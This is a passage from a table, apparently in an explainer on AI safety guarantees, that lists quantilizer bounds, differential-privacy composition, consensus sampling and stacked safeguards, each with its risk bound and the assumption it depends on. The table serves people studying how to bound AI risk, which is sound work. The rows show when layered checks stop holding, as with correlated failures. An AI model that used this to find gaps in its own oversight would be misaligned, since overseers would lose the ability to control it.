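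| A quantilizer used at each of T steps | No sequence becomes more than (1/q)^T times as likely | The trusted source's probabilities at every step |
| 100 private answers at ε = 0.1 | A total ε of 10, or about 5.9 with δ = 0.00001 | Fresh, independent noise for each answer |
| N requests to consensus sampling | Risk at most N × R × the safe models' average risk | At least s models with that average risk on every request |
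| Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time | All fail in at most 10% of cases | Failure rates that stay the same in use |
| The same ten safeguards, with their failure rates multiplied | All fail once in 10 billion cases | Independent failures |
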